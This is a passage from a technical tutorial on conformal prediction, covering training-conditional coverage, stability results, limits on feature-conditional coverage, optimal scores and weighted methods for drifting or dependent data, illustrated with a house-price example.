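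All three methods can be compared on the same eleven houses. The target coverage is 75%, and the number of fits assumes 1,000 new houses, 100 candidate prices for each, and no shortcuts.

| Method | Straight line | Width | Joined dots | Width | Fits | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | 240 to 290 | 50 | 223 to 287 | 64 | 1 | 75% |
| Data augmentation, one fit to all twelve | 250.4 to 287.6 | 37 | every price | infinite | 100,000 | 75% |
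| Data augmentation, leave-one-out scores | 248.5 to 288.2 | 40 | 222.5 to 296.8 | 74 | 1.2 million | 75% |
| Jackknife+ | 248.8 to 288.2 | 39 | 222.5 to 296.8 | 74 | 11 | 58% |

The jackknife+ gives almost the same intervals as data augmentation with leave-one-out scores, but needs 11 fits instead of more than a million. Its 58% guarantee comes from the counting argument with $N = 12$ and $q = 3$, which allows up to five of the twelve houses to be misses. If we know all twelve prices, we can count the actual misses for the straight line by treating each house in turn as the new one. With the new house priced at 280, only the houses of 95, 75 and 105 m² win the nine games that a miss requires, so there are three misses, the most that a single list would allow.

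## Coverage given the data set in hand

Most users collect one data set and use it to predict many new cases. A method with 90% marginal coverage could cover every new case on nine data sets out of ten and none on the tenth. A hospital that collected the tenth data set would get prediction sets that miss the true outcome for every patient.

The hospital needs training-conditional coverage, which is the coverage over new cases with the available data $D_n$ held fixed:

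$$\text{cov}(D_n) = P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid D_n\big).$$

Coverage given the data set in hand varies from one data set to the next, and its average over data sets is the marginal coverage. Sample splitting keeps this coverage close to the target for any model, provided the data are independent draws. Data augmentation needs an extra assumption about the model to do the same.

### The Beta distribution under sample splitting

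With the fitted model held fixed, let $F(t)$ be the probability that a new point's score is at most $t$. The threshold is $S_{(k)}$, the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ calibration scores, so the coverage given the data is $F(S_{(k)})$.

If the scores have a continuous distribution, each $F(S_i)$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Applying $F$ keeps the scores in the same order, so $F(S_{(k)})$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers. It is at most $c$ exactly when at least $k$ of those numbers are at most $c$:

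$$P\big(\text{cov}(D_n) \le c\big) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} c^j (1-c)^{n-j}.$$

This is the distribution function of the Beta$(k, n+1-k)$ distribution. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, the marginal coverage from the rank argument, and its variance is

$$\frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}.$$

The formula does not depend on the model or the data distribution, so a bad model makes the intervals wide but does not make their coverage less predictable.

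In the house example with seven calibration points and a 75% target, $k$ was 6. Coverage is below 50% when at least six of seven uniform numbers are below 1/2, which has probability 8/128. So one calibration set in sixteen gives an interval that misses more than half of all new houses. Larger calibration sets do much better. For a 90% target:

| Calibration points | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
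|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.1% | 2.96 points | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.95 points | 48% | under 0.01% |

Nearly half of all calibration sets fall short of the target at either size. More data only reduces the shortfall.

If scores can tie, coverage tends to be higher, and the Beta distribution becomes a lower bound. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2022) credit Vovk with a simpler bound, under which the chance that coverage falls short of its target by $\Delta$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\Delta^2}$. This bound is loose. With $n = 100$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, it gives 61%, while the true chance is 5.5%.

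*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) uses the Beta distribution to tabulate how many calibration points are needed to keep coverage close to its target. For a 90% target, 128 calibration points keep coverage within 5 percentage points of the target with 95% probability. Keeping it within 1 percentage point takes 3,448 calibration points, and within half a percentage point takes 13,821.

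### Making most data sets meet the target

Some users would rather have coverage of at least 90% on 95% of data sets than an average of 90%. To get this, we run the same method with a smaller error level $\alpha'$, which means using a calibration score of higher rank as the threshold. Let $\delta$ be the share of data sets on which we accept a shortfall, here 5%. We need the smallest rank $k'$ for which the Beta$(k', n+1-k')$ distribution puts probability at most $\delta$ below $1-\alpha$.

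Suppose coverage may fall below 90% on at most 5% of calibration sets. With 100 calibration points, the threshold is then the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which is equivalent to asking for marginal coverage of about 95%. The 96th score leaves a shortfall on 2.4% of calibration sets, whereas the 95th would leave one on 5.8%. With 1,000 points the rank is 916, equivalent to a marginal target of about 91.5%, so the extra width becomes small.

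The simple exponential bound gives a formula for the same adjustment, $\alpha' = \alpha - \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 1,000 points, the formula gives a level of 93.9%, compared with 91.5% from the exact calculation. With 100 points, $\alpha'$ is negative and the interval is infinite, so the exact calculation is worth doing.

Guaranteeing at least 90% coverage with 95% probability also requires a minimum sample size. Even if the threshold is the largest of $n$ scores, coverage falls below 90% with probability $0.9^n$, which is at most 5% only when $n \ge 29$. Without the high-probability requirement, 9 points were enough. Wilks's figure of 46 is the corresponding minimum for a range bounded at both ends.

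### Why exchangeability is not enough here

The derivation assumed independent draws when it treated the $F(S_i)$ as independent. Under exchangeability alone, coverage given the data can be as low as 0. Suppose we shuffle ten cards numbered 1 to 10, turn over nine, and use each card's number as its score. At a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the nine visible numbers. These nine numbers also determine the tenth. If the tenth is 10, the prediction set misses it, and otherwise the set contains it. Coverage given the data is therefore 0 for one data set in ten and 100% for the others, which makes the marginal coverage exactly 90%.

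Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws in all their positive results on this subject. The cards are an awkward case because only one new case remains. Marques F. proves that if an exchangeable sequence can be extended forever and its scores have no ties, the long-run share of future cases that the sets cover has the same Beta distribution as before. This fits de Finetti's theorem, since such a sequence is a mixture of independent draws and the Beta distribution is the same for every component.

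The share of cases covered in a finite batch varies more, because both the batch and the calibration set are random samples. With 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 new cases, its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.95 without the batch's sampling variation.

### A score with zero coverage on a tenth of data sets

Under data augmentation every score depends on every data point, so the scores are no longer independent even when the data are. Bian and Barber proved that permutation invariance does not make up for this. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues give, the features can have any distribution in which no single value has positive probability. There is then an invariant score for which the training-conditional coverage is exactly zero on a share of data sets of at least

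$$\alpha - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right).$$

With a 90% target and 10,000 points, their proof gives a share of at least 6.9%, and the share approaches 10% as $n$ grows.

The proof uses a score based on floor areas. Suppose we have 1,000 houses and a 90% target. We divide the range of floor areas into 1,000 bands that are equally likely to contain a house, and number them 0 to 999. To score a house, we add up the band numbers of all the other houses in the data set and keep the last three digits of the sum. The score is 1 if these digits are below 070, and 0 otherwise. The score is invariant because the sum doesn't depend on the order of the houses.

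For the new house, "all the other houses" are the 1,000 available ones, so every new house gets the same score, whatever its area or price. The last three digits of the sum are equally likely to be anything from 000 to 999, so that score is 1 for 7% of data sets.

For an available house, the sum leaves out its own band number and includes the new house's. Band numbers vary from house to house, so the last three digits of the sum do too, and about 70 of the 1,000 available houses score 1. The threshold is the 901st smallest score, which is 0 unless at least 100 available houses score 1. The chance of that is less than one in a thousand.

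So on 7% of data sets, the new house scores 1, the threshold is 0, and we reject every price for practically every new house. On the other 93%, the new house scores 0 and we keep every price. This is almost the useless procedure from the first section, which returned everything or nothing at random, except that the random draw of the data set now determines the result for all the new cases together.

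Bian and Barber's original proof uses ordinary absolute residuals with an unusual regression model. On the bad data sets, the model predicts 0 for most of the available points and an extremely large number for every new case. The prediction set then lies above nearly all responses.

Nobody would use either construction. The dial score ignores the response, and shifting one house into another band can move the sum to any position on the dial. Bian and Barber call their algorithms "extremely unrealistic". The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every invariant score, so any positive result has to restrict the score.

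A milder failure occurs with a standard model. Bian and Barber simulated 500 points from a linear model with 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 features and fitted ridge regression with a penalty close to zero. They repeated this 200 times for each number of features and measured each method's coverage on 1,000 new points. The coverage of full conformal prediction stayed near 90% except with 500 features, where it was well below 90% on a large fraction of data sets. As with least squares earlier, the fit is unstable when the number of features is close to the number of fitted points. Sample splitting fitted its model to 250 points, so its fit was unstable with 250 features, but its coverage stayed near 90% there too.

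The jackknife+ behaved like full conformal prediction, both in the theorem and in the simulation. For CV+ with $K$ folds of $m$ points, Bian and Barber proved that the miscoverage is at most

$$2\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{m}}$$

on a share $1-\delta$ of data sets. The folds must be large for this to be useful. With ten folds of 1,000 points, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it guarantees coverage of only about 70%.

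### Stable models

Both failures involve models that a few data points can change drastically. Bian and Barber conjectured that algorithmic stability would prevent such failures, and Liang and Barber (2023) proved it in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*.

Nearest-neighbour regression is an example of a stable method. If the model averages the responses of the 10 nearest points out of 1,000, adding one more point changes a given prediction only if the new point is among the 10 nearest, which happens with a probability of about 1%. But with the dial score, adding one house can change every score.

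Liang and Barber need predictions to survive the addition of many points. Let $\beta$ be the average change in the prediction at one of the fitted points when the fit grows from $n+1$ to $n+m$ points. They also enlarge the prediction set slightly, keeping a candidate if its error is at most the usual threshold plus a margin $\gamma$. For independent draws and any $\delta$, the miscoverage given the data is then less than

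$$\alpha + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2\min(n,m)}} + 2\left(\frac{2\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{1/3}$$

with probability at least $1 - 3\delta - (2\beta/\gamma)^{1/3}$.

The proof treats the $m$ extra points as an imaginary test set. If $m$ is large, the share of these points that the prediction sets miss is close to the true miscoverage. Stability ensures that a model fitted to the training and test points together makes nearly the same predictions as the model fitted to the training points alone. The combined fit treats all the points alike, so exchangeability applies to it.

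Because of the cube root, the bound requires a very small $\beta$ at realistic sample sizes. To reduce the last term to 2 percentage points, $\beta$ must be at most $\gamma$ divided by two million. With a margin of 1,000 on a house price, the average prediction could change by no more than 0.0005. The result is more useful for large samples. If the change from adding a single point tends to zero, a margin that shrinks to zero slowly enough gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, up to a vanishing error, on nearly all data sets.

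The margin is hard to remove for full conformal prediction. It lengthens a jackknife+ interval by only $2\gamma$, so it barely changes the coverage if the response has a bounded density. But a full conformal set can consist of many pieces, and Liang and Barber point out that even a small margin could then make the set much larger.

Amann removed the margin by placing a condition on the score instead of the response. Besides stability, the new point's score must not grow without limit as the sample grows, and its density given the data must stay bounded. The coverage of ordinary full conformal prediction then converges to exactly $1-\alpha$ on nearly all data sets. Without the density condition, sets with a margin still have coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in the limit. These results cover general scores and hold for all levels $\alpha$ at once, so in large samples a user may choose $\alpha$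 after looking at the data.

### As many features as data points

Gibbs and Candès (2025), in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, asked why such results would justify all the refits. If the coverage is good because the fitted model converges to a fixed limit, the uncorrected method, which leaves the new point out of the fit, will also work.

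They answered it for regressions in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of data points, so the error in the estimated coefficients converges to a positive constant instead of zero. The assumptions are strong. The response must be a linear function of the features plus independent noise, and the features must be independent random variables, apart from a random scale shared by all the features of one point. The model must be fitted with a penalty on the squared coefficients and either a squared-error loss or a smooth convex one.

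Under these conditions, the training-conditional coverage of full conformal prediction converges to $1-\alpha$, with no margin. The uncorrected method's coverage falls short of $1-\alpha$ by an amount that does not vanish with more data, because in high dimensions every fitted point has substantial leverage, which shrinks its error.

In ordinary least squares with 200 points, 20 features and normal data, errors on the fitted points have a standard deviation about 0.95 times that of the noise, and errors on new points about 1.05 times. A nominal 90% interval from the uncorrected method therefore covers about 86% of new points.

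Gibbs and Candès simulated ridge regression with a penalty weight of 0.1, repeating each setting 100 times and measuring coverage on 2,000 new points. The coverage of full conformal prediction stayed close to 90% for every number of features. The uncorrected method's coverage was too low throughout, visibly so even with 200 points and 10 or 20 features. With 800 points, the coverage of both methods varied little between data sets.

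Different penalties explain the apparent conflict with Bian and Barber's simulation, where full conformal prediction failed on a ridge regression with as many features as points. Bian and Barber added 0.0001 times the squared coefficients to a sum of squared errors over about 500 points, a penalty of about 0.0000002 on the scale of an average error. Gibbs and Candès used a penalty half a million times larger, which keeps the fit stable. Gibbs and Candès prove that ridge regression in their setting is stable in Liang and Barber's sense, although its coefficients do not converge.

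Strict permutation invariance would require choosing the penalty again for every candidate. Gibbs and Candès proved that coverage still converges to the target if the user chooses the penalty from the available data alone, as long as the penalty stays away from zero. In simulations with four times as many points as features, coverage approached 90% about as fast with a penalty chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation as with a fixed one. For the lasso and quantile regression, their calculations are only heuristic, but simulations matched them closely.

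Other work from 2026 drops the invariance assumption and examines stability instead. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) studies independent data whose distribution drifts, and measures how far a method's coverage given the past strays from the target at each step. For models trained as data arrive, its algorithm assumes stability, because such training rarely treats old and new points alike. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves training-conditional coverage of about $1-2\alpha$ without assuming stability, and about $1-\alpha$ if the comparisons between scores are stable.

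### What a user can check

With sample splitting, a user can compute the spread of the coverage before collecting any data, because it depends only on $n$ and $k$. This assumes that the data are independent draws from the population that the new cases will come from, which may not be true.

With data augmentation, the guarantee depends on stability, which we cannot certify from data alone. Liang and Barber cite a 2023 result by Kim and Barber that any assumption-free test for certifying stability has little more power than guessing. Refitting the model without a few random points is still worthwhile, since large changes in the predictions are a clear warning of instability. Having nearly as many features as points is also a warning, as is a penalty close to zero.

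Measuring training-conditional coverage directly requires labelled cases held out of the data set. Given the data set, each such case falls inside its prediction set with probability equal to that coverage, independently of the others. The share of 500 held-out cases that fall inside their sets therefore estimates the coverage with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. This works for any model, stable or not, but the 500 cases cannot be used to improve the fit, and each one needs its own round of augmented fits.

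When the data come from a simulator, a user can generate fresh data sets. Hatstatt and colleagues used this to measure the coverage of full conformal prediction on many data sets. They then looked for the number of calibration points at which sample splitting would show the same spread in coverage, and called it the equivalent calibration set size. A user can compare that number with the number of calibration points an actual split would leave.

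## Limits that both constructions share

Sample splitting and data augmentation both guarantee coverage only on average over new cases. Coverage can be much lower for some groups of cases, and the guarantee does not limit the size of the prediction sets. Both constructions can also lose coverage if the data are not exchangeable.

### Uneven coverage across features

Suppose four houses in five are ordinary and the fifth is unusual, such as a converted mill. A model fitted beforehand predicts too high as often as too low, but its errors, in thousands, average 10 in size for ordinary houses and 40 for unusual ones. If the sizes of the errors follow exponential distributions, an error exceeds $q$ with probability $e^{-q/10}$ for an ordinary house and $e^{-q/40}$ for an unusual one. With absolute residuals as scores and a large calibration set, the threshold for a 90% target solves

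$$0.8\,e^{-q/10} + 0.2\,e^{-q/40} = 0.1,$$

which gives $q \approx 36.8$. The intervals then cover 97.5% of ordinary houses but only 60.1% of unusual ones, and the weighted average is 90%. More data would not change this. Data augmentation gives practically the same intervals, because one more house hardly affects a model fitted to a large data set.

The owner of a converted mill would want feature-conditional coverage, which means coverage at each feature value:

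$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(x) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The textbook regression interval achieves this if the data follow its normal linear model. Can any method achieve it for every distribution?

### Why no useful method covers every feature value

Tibshirani and colleagues prove that if a method has feature-conditional coverage for independent draws from every distribution, then its prediction sets on the real line have infinite expected length whenever no single $x$ has positive probability, as with an exactly measured floor area. Vovk proved a version of this result in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman proved another in 2014. Tibshirani and colleagues derive it from a 1955 theorem on hypothesis testing, but there is also a direct argument.

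Take any distribution $P$ and any feature value $x_0$, say 85 m². Change the distribution of the response at exactly $x_0$ to a uniform distribution between 0 and $L$, and leave everything else alone. Since a house of exactly 85 m² has probability zero, the $n$ available points have the same distribution as before, and so does the set $C(x_0)$ that the method computes from them. But the method must also be valid for the changed distribution. A uniform draw from 0 to $L$ must therefore land in $C(x_0)$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, which means

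$$\frac{E\big[\text{length of } C(x_0) \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } L\big]}{L} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The expected length is at least $(1-\alpha)L$. We chose $L$ freely, so the expected length is infinite.

This argument may look like a technicality because it changes the response at a point of probability zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by replacing each draw from $P$, with a small probability $\epsilon$, with one fixed point $(x, y)$. Then $x$ has positive probability and its response is always $y$, so the method must include $y$ in $C(x)$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If no draw is replaced, the data look the same as draws from $P$. For $n$ points, this happens with probability at least $1 - n\epsilon$, which is 99.9% for 1,000 points and $\epsilon$ of one in a million. Letting $\epsilon$ go to zero shows that, under $P$ itself, $C(x)$ contains $y$ with probability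 at least $1-\alpha$.

This holds for every $y$, including implausible prices. Angelopoulos and colleagues deduce that the set has infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The useless procedure from the first section, which ignores the data, does as well as any other method.

The theorem applies to every $P$ of this kind, including smooth and simple ones. A method cannot give short intervals for well-behaved data and infinite ones only for difficult data, because a finite sample cannot rule out a jump in price at exactly 85 m². Recording areas to the nearest square metre gives each recorded value positive probability, so the theorem's assumption no longer holds. In practice this helps little if a house has ten features, because most combinations of values then occur at most once in the sample.

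We might ask for less, for example 90% coverage within every set of feature values that contains at least 10% of new cases. Running an ordinary conformal method at 99% achieves this, because even if all its misses fall within one such set, they make up at most a tenth of the cases there. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that hardly anything better is possible without assumptions about the distribution.

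In their proof, we sample the data from a very long list of houses, itself drawn from the population. If the list is much longer than $n^2$, we almost never pick the same house twice, so the sample is nearly indistinguishable from fresh draws. Each exact floor area on the list belongs to one house and so to one price. Floor area alone therefore identifies the tenth of houses with the most surprising prices, and the method must cover 90% of them, which means covering 99% of all houses. With normal errors, the intervals are then about ±2.58 standard deviations instead of ±1.64, or 57% wider.

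### Coverage within groups chosen in advance

A method can guarantee coverage within groups that appear many times in the data. We choose the groups before looking at the calibration points, and rank each new case only against the points in its own group. In the example, this gives a threshold of 23.0 for ordinary houses and 92.1 for unusual ones, and coverage is 90% in each group.

The proof adds one step to the rank argument: we condition on which of the $n+1$ positions hold unusual houses. Reordering the unusual houses among themselves does not change those positions, so these houses are still exchangeable after conditioning. If the new house is unusual, its score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the unusual houses' scores. With data augmentation, we can still fit one model to all the houses and use the groups only for the ranking.

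Small groups give unreliable or infinite thresholds. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration points in every group for a finite threshold. With 100 calibration points, about 20 are unusual houses, and their coverage, given the data set in hand, has a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for overall coverage without groups. If we divide the 100 houses into 20 equal groups, every interval is infinite because each group has only five houses.

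The groups can also depend on the response. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and an uninformative classifier gives every patient a 95% probability of being healthy. If the score is minus the label's estimated probability and the target coverage is 90%, the prediction set is {healthy} for everyone. Its coverage is 95%, but it misses every sick patient. To reach the target within each class, we compare the candidate label "sick" only with patients who are sick. They all have the same score as the candidate, so we keep the label, and every patient gets the set {healthy, sick}. This is appropriate because the classifier does not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

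The new case's response is unknown, so its group depends on the candidate response being tested. This doesn't affect coverage, which depends only on the test of the true response, where the case is in its true group. Mondrian conformal prediction is the general method, and it allows groups defined by features, response or both.

Another approach, localized conformal prediction, gives more weight in the ranking to points whose features are close to those of the new case. The goal is approximate coverage near each $x$, but the impossibility theorem still rules out exact coverage at every $x$.

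### The score that gives the smallest sets

Any permutation-invariant score gives the coverage guarantee, so we need another criterion to choose between scores. A natural one is the average size of the sets. Suppose the data are independent draws from a distribution in which the response has density $p(y \mid x)$ given the features. Tibshirani and colleagues ask which method has the smallest sets on average under this distribution, among all methods with at least $1-\alpha$ coverage for every exchangeable distribution. The answer is a conformal method with the score

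$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The theorem holds at every sample size. It assumes that the density is positive everywhere and uses the randomised p-value from an earlier section, which makes coverage exactly $1-\alpha$.

To see why, write the expected size of the set as an average over the true response:

$$E\big[\text{size of } C(X_{n+1})\big] = E\left[\frac{1\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\}}{p(Y_{n+1} \mid X_{n+1})}\right].$$

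Dividing by the density turns an average over likely responses into a sum over all possible ones. Covering a response of density $p$ therefore adds $1/p$ to the size of the prediction set per unit of coverage probability, so low-density responses enlarge the set more for the same gain in coverage.

The universality proof showed that a valid method can exclude the last point in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the orderings of any bag. All orderings are equally likely, so it is best to exclude the points with the lowest density. With ten points in the bag and an 80% target, the method should exclude the new point if it is one of the two with the lowest density. Ranking points by $1/p$ does this. If $\alpha(n+1)$ is not a whole number, randomisation uses up the remaining fraction.

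Peter Hoff published a proof in 2023 that, for data without features, a score of this type is the best among conformal methods. Nick Koning and Sam van Meer extended the comparison to all valid methods in 2025, as part of a theory of prediction sets based on e-values. Tibshirani and colleagues give a simpler proof and also cover length on the whole real line. Earlier results had identified the same score in the limit of large samples.

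The best score does not depend on the available data. If we knew the density, we would not need to fit anything and could use every point for calibration, so sample splitting and data augmentation would coincide. In practice we don't know the density, and the two constructions approximate it in different ways.

### What this means for residual scores

Only the order of the scores matters, so a score is optimal if it ranks points in the same order as $1/p(y \mid x)$. The absolute residual gives this order if the model predicts the mean exactly and the errors have the same normal distribution at every feature value. More generally, the errors must have the same distribution at every feature value, with a symmetric density that decreases away from its centre.

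Skewed errors can make prediction sets longer than necessary. For waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the shortest 90% set runs from 0 to 2.30. Using the distance from the mean as the score gives a set from −0.30 to 2.30, which is 13% longer only because it includes impossible negative times.

If the spread of the errors varies, a common remedy is to divide each residual by an estimate $\hat\sigma(x)$ of the standard deviation at $x$:

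$$s(x, y) = \frac{|y - \hat f(x)|}{\hat\sigma(x)}.$$

This variance-scaled residual gives wider intervals where the response is harder to predict. But for normal errors whose standard deviation depends on $x$, taking the logarithm of the inverse density gives a different score, up to a constant:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{(y - \hat f(x))^2}{2\hat\sigma(x)^2} + \log \hat\sigma(x).$$

The first term ranks points in the same order as the scaled residual. The second raises the scores where the standard deviation is large, so the intervals there become shorter and cover less often. To compensate, the intervals become longer where the standard deviation is small, because each unit of coverage gained there requires less added length.

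We can compute the three kinds of interval exactly in the example of ordinary and unusual houses. Here we scale by the average size of the error, 10 or 40.

| Score | Interval, ordinary houses | Interval, unusual houses | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, unusual | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual | ±36.8 | ±36.8 | 97.5% | 60.1% | 73.5 |
| Scaled residual | ±23.0 | ±92.1 | 90% | 90% | 73.7 |
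| Inverse density | ±27.7 | ±55.5 | 93.8% | 75% | 66.5 |

The prediction sets with the smallest average width cover unusual houses 75% of the time. Giving ordinary and unusual houses equal coverage makes the intervals 11% wider on average. So minimizing width conflicts with equalizing coverage, even when we know the distribution. The inverse density is the right score for a user who cares about total width, but the scaled residual is better for one who needs equal coverage for unusual houses, such as converted mills.

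Tibshirani and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with 500 simulated points whose standard deviation grows in proportion to a single feature. They used the true mean and standard deviation, so the results contain no estimation error. At a 90% target, the scaled intervals were about 12.5% wider on average than the optimal ones.

### How much coverage we lose without exchangeability

House prices drift, sensors age, and new customers differ from old ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* bounds the resulting loss of coverage without any assumption about the distribution of the data. Let $d_i$ measure how much the distribution of the list of scores changes when we swap the $i$-th available point with the new point. The measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions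 are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For both constructions,

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^n d_i.$$

If the data are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is 0 and we recover the usual guarantee.

The proof needs only a small change to the counting argument. Call a score high if at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of the $n+1$ scores lie strictly below it. At most $\alpha(n+1)$ scores can be high, and the method misses the true response exactly when the new score is high. Now swap the new point with point $i$. For a permutation-invariant score, this only exchanges two entries in the list of scores, so the high score moves to position $i$. Therefore

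$$P(S_{n+1} \text{ is high}) \le P(S_i \text{ is high}) + d_i.$$

Adding these inequalities over all $n+1$ positions, with $d_{n+1} = 0$, gives $(n+1)\,P(\text{miss}) \le \alpha(n+1) + \sum d_i$, and dividing by $n+1$ gives the bound.

The loss of coverage can be small even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. Suppose a response follows one distribution on odd days and a slightly different one on even days. A long record would almost certainly reveal the pattern, but a swap of two days would be hard to detect, and the bound depends only on single swaps.

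Coverage can also be too high. If there are no ties, it exceeds $1-\alpha$ by less than $1/(n+1)$ plus the same average of the $d_i$. Coverage falls if the response becomes noisier over time, because the new score tends to be larger than the old ones, and rises if the noise decreases. We can't tell from the bound which will happen, and we can't calculate the bound from the data without further assumptions.

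### Giving recent points more weight

If the distribution drifts, recent points resemble the new one more than old points do. We can use this by giving each available point a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and the new point a weight of 1. We keep a candidate if the points with strictly smaller scores have less than a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. With fixed weights, the bound on the lost coverage becomes

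$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

For independent points, $d_i$ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of point $i$ and the new point. If this distance grows by at most 0.0001 per time step and there are 1,000 available points, we could lose up to 10 percentage points of coverage without weights. With weights that fall by 1% for each step into the past, we lose at most 2 points. If the distribution instead changed suddenly $k$ steps ago, the same weights limit the loss to $0.99^k$, which is about 5 percentage points for $k = 300$.

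Weights reduce the amount of data that the method can use. If the new point has weight 1 and weights fall by 1% with each step into the past, they add up to less than 100. The new point then has more than 1% of the total weight, so a 99.5% target gives an infinite interval however long the record is. If the data are exchangeable, the weights do not weaken the coverage guarantee, because every $d_i$ is 0.

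*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* reports a test on half-hourly electricity records from the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria, covering 1996 to 1999. The task was to predict the amount of electricity transferred between the states from the price and demand in each. The experiment used 3,444 records taken between 9:00 and noon and, after a short initial period, predicted each record from all the earlier ones. It compared three versions of data augmentation with linear regression at a 90% coverage target. The first used no weights, the second used weights in the ranking, and the third also used them in fitting the model, with the random swap described in an earlier section. The control repeated the experiment on a random reordering of the records, which makes them exchangeable.

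| Method | Coverage, original order | Width, original order | Coverage, shuffled | Width, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 0.639 |
| Weights in the ranking | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 0.652 |
| Weights in the ranking and the fit | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 0.663 |

The unweighted method lost almost five percentage points of coverage overall. Most of the loss came around the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier, and coverage recovered afterwards. Shuffling the records removed the loss, so their order caused it, not the regression model. Using weights in the ranking restored most of the coverage but widened the intervals. Weighting the fit as well gave the narrowest intervals, because the model followed the drift.

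Weights were less successful in a second experiment, on the change in Democratic votes between the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. The experiment used the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the other 1,957, imitating election night, when eastern counties tend to report first. The unweighted method with linear regression covered only 74.3% of the new counties at a 90% target. Weights based on how similar the counties had been in 2016 raised the coverage to 82.0%, and also weighting the fit raised it to 84.0%. The remaining gap shows how hard it is to guess in advance which points are comparable.

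### Known shifts and weighted ranks

We can restore the full coverage guarantee if we know exactly how the new cases differ from the old ones. The main example is covariate shift, where the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the response given the features does not. Ryan Tibshirani and three co-authors extended conformal prediction to this case in 2019.

Let $p$ be the density of the features in the available data and $q$ their density among new cases. In the exchangeable case, each point in the bag is equally likely to be the new one. Now a point is more likely to be the new one if its features are more common among new cases, and its probability is proportional to the ratio

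$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The conformal p-value becomes the total weight of the points whose scores are at least as large as the new point's, divided by the total weight of all $n+1$ points.

Suppose the available data contain 20% unusual houses, as before, but half of the new houses are unusual. The threshold of 36.8 then covers only 78.8% of the new houses. Ordinary houses get a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and unusual ones $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. With a large calibration set, the weighted threshold is 64.7, which restores average coverage to 90% but still covers the two groups unevenly, with 99.8% of ordinary houses and 80.2% of unusual ones covered.

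For a drifting distribution, we can guess a fixed weight for each time step, and the method keeps its guarantee under exchangeability whatever we guess. The weights for covariate shift, however, depend on the features and must be accurate. If we badly estimate the ratio of the new feature density to the earlier one, we can lose coverage even when the data are exchangeable. If new cases come from a region with no earlier points, the ratio is infinite there and no weighting helps.

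Barber and Tibshirani show that both kinds of weighting use the same procedure. We reveal some information about the data, such as the bag, and then assume a probability for each way the data could have been ordered. If the assumed probabilities are correct, the coverage guarantee holds exactly. If they are approximate, coverage falls by at most a total variation distance between the assumed and true probabilities. A similar weighting works for label shift, in which the class proportions change but the distribution of features within each class does not.

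None of this applies when the shift is large and unknown. For that case, Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 to adjust $\alpha$ after each prediction, raising it if recent sets have covered too often and lowering it if they have covered too rarely. This gives a weaker guarantee, that coverage is close to its target on average over a long stream of predictions.

### Dependent data

Strong dependence over time can ruin coverage even if nothing else about the process changes. Suppose a price moves each day by an independent random step that is equally likely to be up or down. We use the price itself as the score, so that we get an upper limit for tomorrow's price, and have 99 days of prices. At a 99% target, the limit is the highest price so far. For exchangeable data, tomorrow's price would exceed it with probability 1%. For this random walk the probability is

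$$\binom{198}{99} \Big/ 4^{99} \approx 5.7\%.$$

A better score solves the problem. If the model predicts that tomorrow's price will equal today's, its errors are the daily steps, which are independent draws from one distribution. Ranking the new error against earlier errors then gives exactly the intended coverage. The bound on lost coverage uses the distribution of the scores rather than that of the data because the scores can be exchangeable, or nearly so, when the data are not.

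*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* proves a similar result for linear regression. Even if the features form a strongly dependent series, swapping two points hardly changes the distribution of the least-squares residuals, provided the errors around the true line are independent normal draws and the number of features is small compared with $\sqrt{n}$.

A model rarely removes all the dependence, and recent work asks how much coverage sample splitting loses when some of it remains. The usual assumption is that the series is mixing, which means that its distant past and its future are nearly independent. The mixing time is roughly how many steps this takes. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) describes a 2024 result that the loss is at most of the order of

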